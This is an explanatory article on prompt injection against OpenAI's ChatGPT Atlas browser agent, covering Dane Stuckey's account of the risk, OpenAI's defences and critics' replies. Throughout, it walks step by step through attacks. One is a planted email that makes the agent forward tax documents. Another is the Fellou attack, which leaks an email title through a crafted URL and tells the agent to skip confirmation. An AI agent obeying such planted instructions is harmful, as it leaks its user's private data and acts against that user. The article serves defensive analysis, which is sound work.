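# Dane Stuckey on prompt injection in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser

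## Dane Stuckey, ChatGPT Atlas and how prompt injection works

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser that OpenAI released on 21 October 2025 and retired in August 2026. It contained a browser agent, an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. Such agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the AI system reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. The day after the release, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem".

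Stuckey came to OpenAI from Palantir, a data analytics company, where he had also been chief information security officer (CISO). He joined Palantir in 2014 and has a background in digital forensics and incident response, according to Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies*. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reports that he spent more than ten years in senior security roles there, including over six as CISO. He announced his move on 15 October 2024. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024), he was at first to share the job with Matt Knight, whom OpenAI had promoted a month earlier. Stuckey was OpenAI's CISO when Atlas came out a year later.

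### The browser and its agent

Atlas was an ordinary browser in most respects. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) noted on launch day that Atlas ran on Chromium, the open-source engine inside Google's Chrome, and that the AI company Perplexity already had a similar browser, Comet. New users could import bookmarks, saved passwords and history from their old browser. A panel beside the page let them ask ChatGPT about whatever they were looking at. The first version ran only on macOS.

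OpenAI first offered agent mode as a preview for subscribers on its Plus, Pro and Business plans. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a user planning a dinner party gives the agent a recipe, and the agent finds a grocery store, fills a cart and orders the ingredients to the house. The model did this by viewing each page and then clicking and typing in the user's own browser.

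It matters a great deal that this was the user's own browser, because websites use the browser to remember who has signed in. When someone signs in, the site checks the password once and gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data containing a hard-to-guess identifier. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, and the site treats those requests as coming from the account's owner. This is called a logged-in session, and it means people don't have to type a password for every email they open. It also means that a stolen cookie can be as useful as a stolen password. For this reason, when OpenAI closed Atlas, it told users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to handle cookie and session files as sensitive data.

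An agent inside the browser inherits these sessions. The bank or webmail provider receives the right cookie and cannot easily tell whether the user or the agent is acting. The agent can therefore do more or less whatever the user can on any site where the user is signed in.

OpenAI prevented the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or reaching other apps on the computer. The agent also could not read saved passwords or use autofill data, according to the help page, which Simon Willison, a British programmer and early sceptic of browser agents, quoted on his weblog on launch day (Willison, 2025). This last restriction protects less than it seems to, because an agent that is already inside the mailbox doesn't need the password. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Srini Devadas, a computer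 scientist at MIT, as saying that "if attackers can trick the AI assistant, it is as if you were tricked".

Users could avoid the problem by choosing logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without their saved logins. It ignored existing cookies and entered an account only with the user's specific approval. However, without access to a user's mailbox, the agent could not help with email.

### An attack, step by step

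OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an unsigned company post from December of that year, sets out a hypothetical case that shows all the working parts. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. An attacker sends the user an email. Its text tells an AI agent to ignore the user's request and forward the user's tax documents to an address that the attacker controls. The attacker has not broken into anything and needs only to know where to send the message.
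2. The email sits unread in the inbox. The user, who knows nothing of it, asks the agent to review the unread emails and summarise the key points.
3. The agent opens the mailbox through the user's logged-in session and reads the messages, including the attacker's. It cannot skip that one, because reading unread mail is the task.
4. The model treats the attacker's sentences as instructions. It leaves the summary, finds the tax documents and forwards them.
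5. The email provider delivers the message as it would any other, since the request came from the owner's session.

The story omits that OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential steps, including sending an email. A real attack would also have to bypass that confirmation or rely on an inattentive user to approve it. Still, the case is not far-fetched, since the same post describes an attack through a planted email that had worked against the agent in OpenAI's own tests.

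An attacker doesn't always need the agent to send anything. Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated this on an AI browser called Fellou, and Willison reproduced the text of the attack. Text on a web page instructed the agent to open the user's Gmail, read the title of the most recent email, and visit an address on the attacker's site with that title added to the end. It also instructed the agent never to ask the user for confirmation. Loading a page is an ordinary browser action, but here it gives the attacker the title, because a web server can record every address that visitors request.

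An ordinary browser keeps websites apart, so a page from one site cannot read a mailbox open in another tab. The Fellou attack got around this separation without breaking it, by working through the agent, which has the user's access and can open any tab.

OpenAI lists emails, web pages, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts as places where attackers can hide instructions. The text can be white on a white background, as Nolan mentions, so that the model can read it but a person can't see it. Brave got instructions into Comet through a screenshot containing text too faint for people to see. The harm also varies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example in which someone asks an AI to research apartments, and a hidden instruction in one listing makes it recommend that listing regardless of the person's criteria. That attack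 doesn't require the user to be logged in to anything, so logged-out mode wouldn't prevent it.

### Why the model obeys

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. In the tax example, the sequence contains OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's request and then the contents of the inbox. These don't arrive through separate channels, so "Forward the tax documents" looks like an instruction wherever it appears.

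The term prompt injection dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C, explains the cause. Developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then rely on the model's answer "as if there were a robust boundary" between the two, but current models enforce no such boundary. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so.

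Labeling untrusted text is an obvious defense, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore orders in that text. A developer can put markers around an email and tell the model not to treat anything between them as an order. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in a passage that Willison quotes, reply that attackers will write the markers themselves, and that if a model learns to rank some instructions above others, attackers will claim the higher rank. Ordinary software can strip forged markers from an email before the model reads it, which weakens the first objection. But their main point holds even when every marker is in the right place. Whether the model follows the developer's rule depends on its training, and an attacker can keep rewording the message until that training fails.

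Training still helps. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and David C lists such methods among those that make an attack harder. But they give the model only a strong tendency to make this distinction, while a security engineer would want a rule it always follows.

Even with better labels, the model could not simply ignore every request it finds in an email, because people want agents to act on what they read. An accountant's email may legitimately ask for tax documents by Friday, and a user who has told the agent to deal with the mail probably wants them sent. The model has to judge which requests its user would endorse. This is why OpenAI advises against broad orders such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Under such an order, an attacker's request to forward documents can pass for part of the job, whereas it would plainly be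 off the task if the user had asked only for a summary. Attackers appear to have noticed this, as OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, more than crude commands to disregard earlier instructions.

### How it differs from phishing and from a software bug

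OpenAI often compares prompt injection to phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Both attacks work by deceiving someone or something that has the power to act. But a phishing email works only if a person reads it, believes it and acts on it, and a wary person can delete it. In the tax example, the user makes a sensible request and never reads the email, so the AI has to be on guard. George Chalhoub of University College London similarly told Nolan that with a normal browser, the user had to take several actions before an attack could succeed, whereas an AI browser is already reading content and making decisions.

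A second difference between agents and employees is that many users share the same model. A wording that works on one agent therefore has a good chance of working on others, while a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next. But OpenAI can also retrain the model once and send the improved version to everybody, which no company can do with its staff.

The comparison with software bugs fails for a different reason. A bug is a mistake in code, and once the developers find it, they can issue a patch that fixes it on every machine that installs it. The bug most like prompt injection is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a query. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database runs that data as instructions, as in the email example, and the visitor may be able to copy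 or alter everything stored there.

Developers can prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries. The website sends the query with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the placeholder's value, so the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults.

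Nobody has an equivalent fix for language models, because the fix depends on a machine that handles commands and data differently, and a language model handles both as tokens. OpenAI can train a model to resist a particular attack, but a reworded version may still get through. David C prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Classical confused deputies can be fixed, but on this view language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should expect some attacks to succeed and limit what the model can do. David C writes that there is "a good chance" that no full fix will ever come, which is a judgement about the present technology rather than a proof.

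### The end of Atlas

Atlas lasted less than ten months. Goodwin's *OpenAI sets Aug. 9 end date for ChatGPT Atlas* reports that James Sun of OpenAI announced on X in July 2026 that the company would retire the browser, with a target date of 9 August. OpenAI's later help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms that Atlas is gone and no longer receives updates.

OpenAI attributed the closure to consolidation. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, had earlier confirmed a plan to merge Atlas, the ChatGPT app and the coding tool Codex into one desktop program. Neowin's *OpenAI to merge Atlas browser, ChatGPT, and Codex* says the aim was to reduce fragmentation and speed up development. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, likewise describes a reorganization rather than a retreat from browsing. Sun credited Atlas users with teaching the company how agents can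 help people work on the web. The closure notice mentions security only as a reason for users to switch promptly, since a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates.

The agent's work passed to the new ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser, and to a Chrome extension. The built-in browser can log in to accounts. It can also download files, which Atlas did not allow its agent to do. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI recommends the Chrome extension for tasks that require the user to be signed in already. So even after Atlas, an agent can still read strangers' text while logged in to the user's accounts, the combination that made the tax-document attack possible. OpenAI's standing page, also titled *Understanding prompt injections*, still calls defence against them "a challenge across the AI industry".

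## What Stuckey said and the defences he described

OpenAI said little at launch about how it would stop such attacks. Its announcement listed some restrictions on the agent and otherwise referred readers to a July document about ChatGPT agent, the earlier product behind agent mode. The next day Stuckey published a long post on X. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called the post the most detailed account so far. When Nolan asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to Stuckey's remarks.

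### The argument of the post

Stuckey first wrote that the agent makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it, such as trying to buy the wrong product or forgetting to check with the user before an important step. Attackers using prompt injection, he wrote, may want only to bias the agent's opinion while it shops, or they may want it to fetch and leak private data, such as credentials or sensitive information from email. OpenAI's long-term goal is for people to trust the agent with their browser as they would their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". But Stuckey called prompt injection an unsolved problem and expected that "our adversaries will spend significant time and resources" on it.

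Stuckey never explicitly defended releasing a product with that admission, but his post contains the basis for a reasonable defence. People use many things that aren't fully secure, such as email. The important questions are how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Layers of protection can make attacks succeed less often, and users can limit the damage by keeping the agent out of their accounts or giving it narrow tasks. OpenAI can also learn things from real use that it can't learn in a laboratory, and Stuckey introduced his measures as ways both to protect users and to improve the models. On this view, people who understand the risks can use the agent productively now, while research continues.

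How good this argument is depends on the measures, and some of them can do much more than others.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Stuckey wrote that OpenAI had used "novel model training techniques" to reward the model for ignoring malicious instructions. He gave no details, but *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a version of the method. The model practises on tasks that contain a planted instruction, and it earns a reward for both resisting the instruction and finishing the user's task. The second condition matters because an agent that refused to do anything would be safe but useless.

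OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gives some idea of how far training had got three months before Atlas. OpenAI tested the model without the other protections and compared it with two versions of Operator, its previous browser agent. The figures are the share of attacks each model resisted in a visual browser.

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator o3 | Operator 4o |
|---|---|---|---|
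| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must first go and fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The tax-document attack belongs in the last row, where the model failed a third of the time. The model also did worse than Operator o3 on both kinds of theft. OpenAI drew these cases from its red-teaming, so they were probably harder than most that users would meet, and the failure rate does not estimate everyday risk. Still, the results explain why OpenAI did not want to rely on training alone.

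Training may also look more effective in tests than it is. According to Wallace and colleagues, collections of known attacks are small, and a model can learn to resist the patterns in them while remaining vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack until it works.

### Guardrails, monitors and rapid response

Stuckey also mentioned "overlapping guardrails" and new systems to detect and block attacks, without saying what they were. OpenAI gave a little more detail in its unsigned November explainer, which described automated, AI-powered monitors that look for injections and block them. Engineers can update a monitor quickly when they learn of a new attack. The monitors can also catch people developing injections on OpenAI's own platform before they try them on anyone.

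Attacks that read like ordinary business correspondence are hard for a monitor to detect. In March 2026 OpenAI staff conceded that systems which sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss fully developed attacks. Spotting one is as difficult as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. Their example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It was disguised as a follow-up about restructuring materials and stated that any AI assistant reading it had full authorisation to process employee profiles. It worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user made one particular request.

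Rapid response is based on the assumption that some attacks will get through. Stuckey prioritised systems that help OpenAI identify and block attack campaigns as it becomes aware of them. This should work well against someone who sends the same text to 100,000 inboxes. It doesn't protect people whose agents read the text before OpenAI noticed it, and a single careful email to one finance director may never create a pattern for OpenAI to notice.

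Stuckey described the research behind these protections as defence in depth, in which one layer can catch what another misses. To use invented figures, if training alone stopped 90% of attacks, a monitor alone 80% and the user alone half, only 1% would succeed, provided the layers failed independently. They probably don't fail independently, because the model, the monitor and the user all judge the same story from the attacker, and one that fools the model is more likely than average to fool the others. A hard limit, such as the ban on downloading files, adds more protection because no story can change it.

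Confirmation requests are not a hard limit, because whether the agent asks depends at least partly on how OpenAI trained it. In the July tests, the agent asked in 91% of the relevant cases, which the company considered an underestimate, and in at least 99.9% of the most serious ones, such as financial transactions. These are good results, but OpenAI ran the tests to measure ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can tell the agent not to ask, as in the Fellou attack.

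### Logged-out mode and the shopping cart

Logged-out mode protects users by keeping the agent out of their accounts. Even if an attacker completely fools the model into trying to forward the tax documents, it can't get past the mailbox's login page without the user's cookies. Users could also choose which sites the agent was logged in to, as Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) explained, so an agent buying groceries could use the shop's account but not the mailbox.

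This makes logged-out mode the strongest of the measures Stuckey listed, but it protects an account only until the user approves a login, and it doesn't protect private information the user has typed into the conversation.

Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that doesn't require an account. He wrote that logged-in mode was, at the time, most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". He said that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than telling it to "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".

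For the grocery request, the agent mostly reads the shop's own pages and has one small job, and the user can check the cart before paying. For the email request, it reads text from strangers under much broader instructions, and the user can't get a document back once the agent has sent it to an attacker.

The phrase "very trusted sites" gives users limited guidance, because even trusted sites can contain text written by strangers. Inboxes at a large email provider are full of it, and shops carry product reviews and listings by outside sellers. The danger depends on who wrote the words on the page, which a user often can't know before sending the agent there. Dealing with a full inbox is also a chore people would like to hand over, so following Stuckey's advice means giving up some of the most useful things an agent could do.

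### Watch Mode

Stuckey described Watch Mode, which alerted the user when the agent was on a sensitive site and required them to keep the tab active while it worked. If they moved away, the agent would pause. OpenAI had carried the feature over from Operator. According to the July document, Watch Mode in ChatGPT agent came on when the agent was, for example, logged in to an email or bank account. It then stayed on for the rest of the task and also paused the agent if the user became inactive.

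The purpose was to prevent a hijacked agent from working unseen. In the tax example, a user with the mailbox on screen would at least have a chance to notice the agent searching for documents instead of writing a summary. But software can check that a tab is active much more easily than that the user is paying attention. In November OpenAI compared watching the agent to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car, though people find it hard to supervise a machine that nearly always gets things right. An agent may also finish a harmful step before its user understands what it is doing.

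Watch Mode also depends on Atlas recognising a site as sensitive. A forum or a recipe page probably wouldn't qualify, although an attacker can plant instructions there as easily as anywhere else. Watch Mode could then help only if the agent went on to open a sensitive site such as the user's bank or email.

### The comparison with computer viruses

Stuckey ended by comparing prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. He wrote that as AI grows more capable, the technology, society and the strategy for reducing risk have to "co-evolve". He thought it was important, as with viruses, for everyone to understand responsible usage, including prompt injection, so that people could learn to benefit from AI safely. He also promised more safety controls over time for both companies and individuals.

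The comparison supports his case for releasing Atlas. Viruses never went away, but people kept using computers while the software improved and they learned some better habits. The comparison also implies that users share responsibility for security, and OpenAI acted on that by informing them of the risk. Before users started agent mode, Atlas displayed a warning that "there is always some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards". Axios reported in *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* that the company also posted tips about prompt injection on Instagram the following weekend. OpenAI used the virus comparison again in November.

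The history of computer viruses doesn't show how much users can contribute to defence. Willison doubts that the average person ever learned to avoid viruses. In mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the security researcher Michael Bargury agrees that prompt injection is malware but says more training won't help.

### The automated attacker of December 2025

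Two months later, in an unsigned post on 22 December, OpenAI showed how it was carrying out the training and rapid-response parts of the plan. Stuckey's own contribution was brief; Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes him as saying that the company was investing heavily in "automated red teaming, reinforcement learning, and rapid response loops".

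The idea was to train one AI model to attack another. OpenAI had been working on this for some time. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had already applied the approach to indirect prompt injection in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive in outside content such as a web page, while in a direct one the user types them into the chat. The indirect kind is the main concern for browser agents.

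For Atlas, OpenAI gave the attacker model goals such as making the agent send an email or a bank payment. The attacker drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator, which runs the target agent as if it had come across that text. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. It repeats this several times before producing a final version. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the strategies that worked. OpenAI chose this method partly because a realistic attack can take many steps, and whether it succeeded may be clear only at the end.

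OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the successful attacks, focusing on those the current agent fails to resist. Its engineers also use the records to improve the monitors and the standing instructions around the model. By the time of the post, OpenAI had released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users.

OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because its attacker model can see the target's private reasoning. The attacker led agents through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. This is good evidence that the method finds new attacks, but weaker evidence that few remain, since outsiders may try attacks that OpenAI's model didn't.

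In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply. After the update, the safeguards caught this attack, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*.

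Blocking one attack is weak evidence that the next will be blocked, and OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update. Tech Digest reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had published such a comparison for successive versions of its own browser agent, tested against an adaptive attacker.

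OpenAI did publish numbers in July 2026 for GPT-Red, a larger successor to the December attacker. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model found a working indirect injection against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against the main version of GPT-5.6, but 3.77% of indirect ones did.

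The method Stuckey had backed seems to work, but a 3.77% success rate for attacks is not negligible. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who tried twenty different emails would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues note that real attackers should do worse, because the test left out the protections around the model, but they still write that robustness "remains far from solved".

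### From "unsolved" to "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"

In October Stuckey called prompt injection "unsolved", which leaves open whether anyone will ever solve it. In December OpenAI was more pessimistic, predicting that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Stuckey didn't write that prediction or commit to it in his October post, although his comparison to viruses suggests a similar view.

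If the forecast is right, the argument for releasing the agent has to change a little. "Usable while research goes on" suggests a temporary arrangement, as does the word "today" in Stuckey's advice about when to stay logged in. Without a full solution, users would have to keep limiting the agent's access and checking its work for as long as they use it, and OpenAI would have to keep paying to find and fix new attacks. OpenAI could reasonably aim to make attacks rare and expensive, but it could not promise to end them. It could still aim for an agent that users trust as they would a colleague, since even careful colleagues sometimes fall for fraud.

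The bigger change is to the product's design, which would permanently have to limit what a fooled model can do, as David C advised. OpenAI's staff reached the same conclusion in March 2026, comparing the model to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to deceive the worker now and then, so its software caps the refunds. A browser agent needs similar limits, and by then OpenAI had added one called Safe Url, which checks for private information being sent to a third party.

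More recent results make the forecast look less certain than it did in December. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reports that no attack on its Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Rates this low may be good enough for many tasks. They may not be good enough for an unsupervised agent with access to a mailbox, because an attacker can keep sending emails at almost no cost.

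## What the critics answered

Stuckey's critics mostly agreed with him that prompt injection was unsolved. Simon Willison and Michael Bargury praised him for discussing it in public but disagreed with him about the remedy. Others thought OpenAI should not have released the agent at all.

### Willison and the failing grade

On launch day, Willison had written that the risks of browser agents felt "insurmountably high" and that Atlas's main defence seemed to be the user watching everything the agent did. Stuckey's post improved his opinion of OpenAI but not of browser agents. He liked rapid response "a lot" because OpenAI can monitor its entire user base for new attack patterns, so each attack should work only briefly. He added that an attack would still be bad news for its first victims. He called logged-out mode "very smart", and he often has coding agents operate a browser without his logins.

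But Willison did not think guardrails could solve the problem. He wrote that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find any way past them, however obscure. Four months earlier, he had answered the common objection that no security fix works every time by arguing that parameterised queries protect completely against SQL injection (Willison, 2025). If a developer applies them wrongly, he argued, someone can report the mistake and the developer can correct it. He added that if they were only 99% effective, nothing people do online that relies on SQL databases would be safe.

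A small failure rate matters when attacks can be repeated. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | 1% success rate | 0.1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | over 99% | 39% |

Making the agent ten times harder to fool helps, but an attacker can regain roughly the same chance of success by trying ten times as often.

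OpenAI could reply that real attempts aren't independent, and test results support this. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reproduced Anthropic's figures for a model released that November. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while at least one succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that show a proportionally wider gap. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, where independence would give 38%. The likely reason is that an average mixes situations where almost any attack works with others where almost none does, and repeated attempts don't help much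 in the second group.

So the simple formula overestimates the risk, but a 63% attack success rate is still terrible for anything connected to a mailbox. The lack of independence between attempts can also help an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure. Anyone with a subscription could have practised hundreds of times on their own copy of the agent before sending a victim the first email.

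OpenAI's better reply is that it can catch attackers before they make many attempts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the attacker for good. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before OpenAI catches them, however many times they are willing to try. This fits the aim in OpenAI's December post of making attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". This defence works only if OpenAI notices failed attempts, including practice ones, and can stop the same person from returning under another name.

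I think this leaves Willison right about the mailbox and less clearly right about everything else.

A shopping agent with no access to private accounts could be worth using even if it sometimes failed, but if an agent can read a user's inbox, one successful attack by email might expose years of correspondence.

Willison also objected that logged-in mode requires users to decide which sites to trust and how much freedom to give the agent, which he called "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". He rejected Stuckey's comparison of the agent to a trusted colleague or friend. He said he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, whereas an AI system cannot be held accountable.

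The point about accountability applies more to betrayal than to deception. A friend who falls for a fraudulent email hasn't abused anyone's trust, and the threat of consequences would have helped only by making the friend more careful. People also trust things that feel no shame, such as car brakes, partly because a manufacturer answers for them when they fail. The objection therefore raises the question of whether OpenAI would answer for its agent.

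Willison also tried Watch Mode, which was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. The day after launch, he tested it briefly on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online bank. Neither site seemed to trigger it, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. Stuckey had promised a pause when the user left the tab, so Atlas may still have counted the tab as active when Willison switched applications. That wouldn't explain why he saw no sign of Watch Mode at the bank. He concluded only that he wanted to see the feature working before he counted it as a meaningful protection.

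### Bargury and the lesson of antivirus software

Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and later tested Atlas. On his blog, mbgsec, he strongly agreed with Stuckey that prompt injection resembles malware, and wrote that he had used the comparison himself for almost two years. But he drew the opposite lesson. Antivirus programs relied on long lists of known malicious files, and attackers produced new files. Bargury expects "giant lists of bad prompts" to fail in the same way, even if training hides the list inside a model's weights. He called blocking one more prompt "a PR strategy" because attackers can now generate working prompts automatically.

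As evidence, Bargury cited OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a method of training models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI had announced it about eighteen months earlier, and Bargury said it had no impact on attackers.

Comparing training to a list is a little unfair, because a trained model can resist wordings it has never seen, while a list catches only what is on it. Bargury's stronger claim, that some wording will always get through, may well be true. How much that matters depends on how long it takes an attacker to find one.

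He wants hard boundaries instead. In Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, written after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, he distinguishes "soft boundaries", which a model learns, from "hard boundaries", which software enforces. Attackers can get past both, but getting past a hard boundary takes a bug, which developers can fix. A soft boundary only makes an attack less likely to succeed, so it can fail even when it is working as designed. One of his examples of a hard boundary is in Salesforce's Einstein assistant, which displays customer records to the user without having the model read them, so instructions planted in a record never reach the model.

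A later case shows both the value of hard limits and their weakness. Anthropic allowed Claude to open only web addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. This limit would have stopped the Fellou attack, which needed the agent to build an address containing stolen text. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison recounts in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that Ayush Paul made a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out its user's name by clicking through them. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links, which blocked the attack however it was worded.

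Bargury acknowledges that hard limits make agents less useful, and he complains that companies keep removing them under market pressure. The limits also work best where a developer controls the whole environment, which is hardly true of the open web. Willison expected Watch Mode to cover all of GitHub. Bargury agreed that a rule requiring a human to be present was the right kind of protection, but thought applying it to whole sites was "way too broad" because it would restrict the agent and tire users until they became complacent. He liked logged-out mode but made a similar criticism, asking whether people would use it "when logged in mode is right there".

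Narrower limits may avoid some of this. In mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Bargury discussed a Meta framework under which an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. He approved of running a browser agent without saved session data, which is close to what logged-out mode did. But he saw a big problem with email, because an inbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers. If the agent has to read the inbox, the remaining option is to restrict what it can do afterwards, for instance by letting it summarise the mail while software blocks it from sending anything without the user.

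OpenAI moved some way in this direction in June 2026, when it began offering Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests so that a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Willison (2026) welcomed it because the restrictions don't depend on an AI's judgement, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. Stuckey wrote that Lockdown Mode "is not meant for everyone" and recommended it to people at elevated risk, for whom he thought the loss of functionality worthwhile. He and Bargury therefore agree that hard limits work and that they reduce functionality, but Bargury would build agents around them, while OpenAI leaves this one for users to turn on.

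### Ottenheimer and the dispute over release

Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, takes the harshest view. In flyingpenguin's *OpenAI CISO Admits They Have Become the Theranos of AI*, he argues that OpenAI knew it could not solve the problem, knew that attackers would exploit it, and released the browser anyway. He thinks the admission shields the company from liability by letting it blame users who misjudge which sites are "very trusted". He reads rapid response as a plan to learn from the first victims, and logged-out mode as advice not to use the main feature.

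Ottenheimer concedes that Stuckey described the attacks precisely and did not pretend the technology worked. He even contrasts him with Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, which rather undermines the title of his post. But he spends much of the post accusing Stuckey of deliberately enabling harm to suit government buyers. He infers this from Stuckey's years at Palantir and from OpenAI's government work, but neither is evidence of such an intention. He also treats Willison's brief trial as proof that Watch Mode failed, and takes Stuckey's warning that adversaries would try hard as an admission that they would succeed on a huge scale.

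The argument about release doesn't depend on those accusations, and more moderate critics made versions of it. Axios reported that some security experts thought the risks of AI browsers outweighed what the browsers could do so far. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, wrote in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI's Atlas browser promises ultimate convenience* (2025) that independent researchers should test such browsers rigorously before they became mainstream, and that OpenAI should "prove, not simply promise" that its safeguards would work.

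When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for releasing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* quotes him as saying that it was important "to begin learning from contact with reality" while people adopted the tools carefully and slowly. He advised against using the agent for important tasks or with much personal information. The Decoder accepted that learning might require real use, but said that with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, there would almost certainly be victims.

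Atlas's agent reached fewer people than that, since OpenAI offered it as a preview to paying subscribers, and nobody had to turn it on. Both points count in favour of release. The argument that OpenAI needed to release the agent to learn from it is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI's automated attacker later showed that the company could discover a good deal without exposing customers. But it did need real use to learn what criminals would try and how people would respond to warnings.

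Disclosing the risk answers the charge of deception. It also lets people who understand the danger accept it for a purpose they value, as Willison did two months later when he used Anthropic's browser agent to find a setting in his Cloudflare account. It doesn't help people who don't understand the warning. George Chalhoub told Nolan that most people who download these browsers don't understand what they are sharing, "so they're not really opting in knowingly". Users also can't tell from a notice that there is "always some risk" whether an attack might succeed one time in ten or one in a million.

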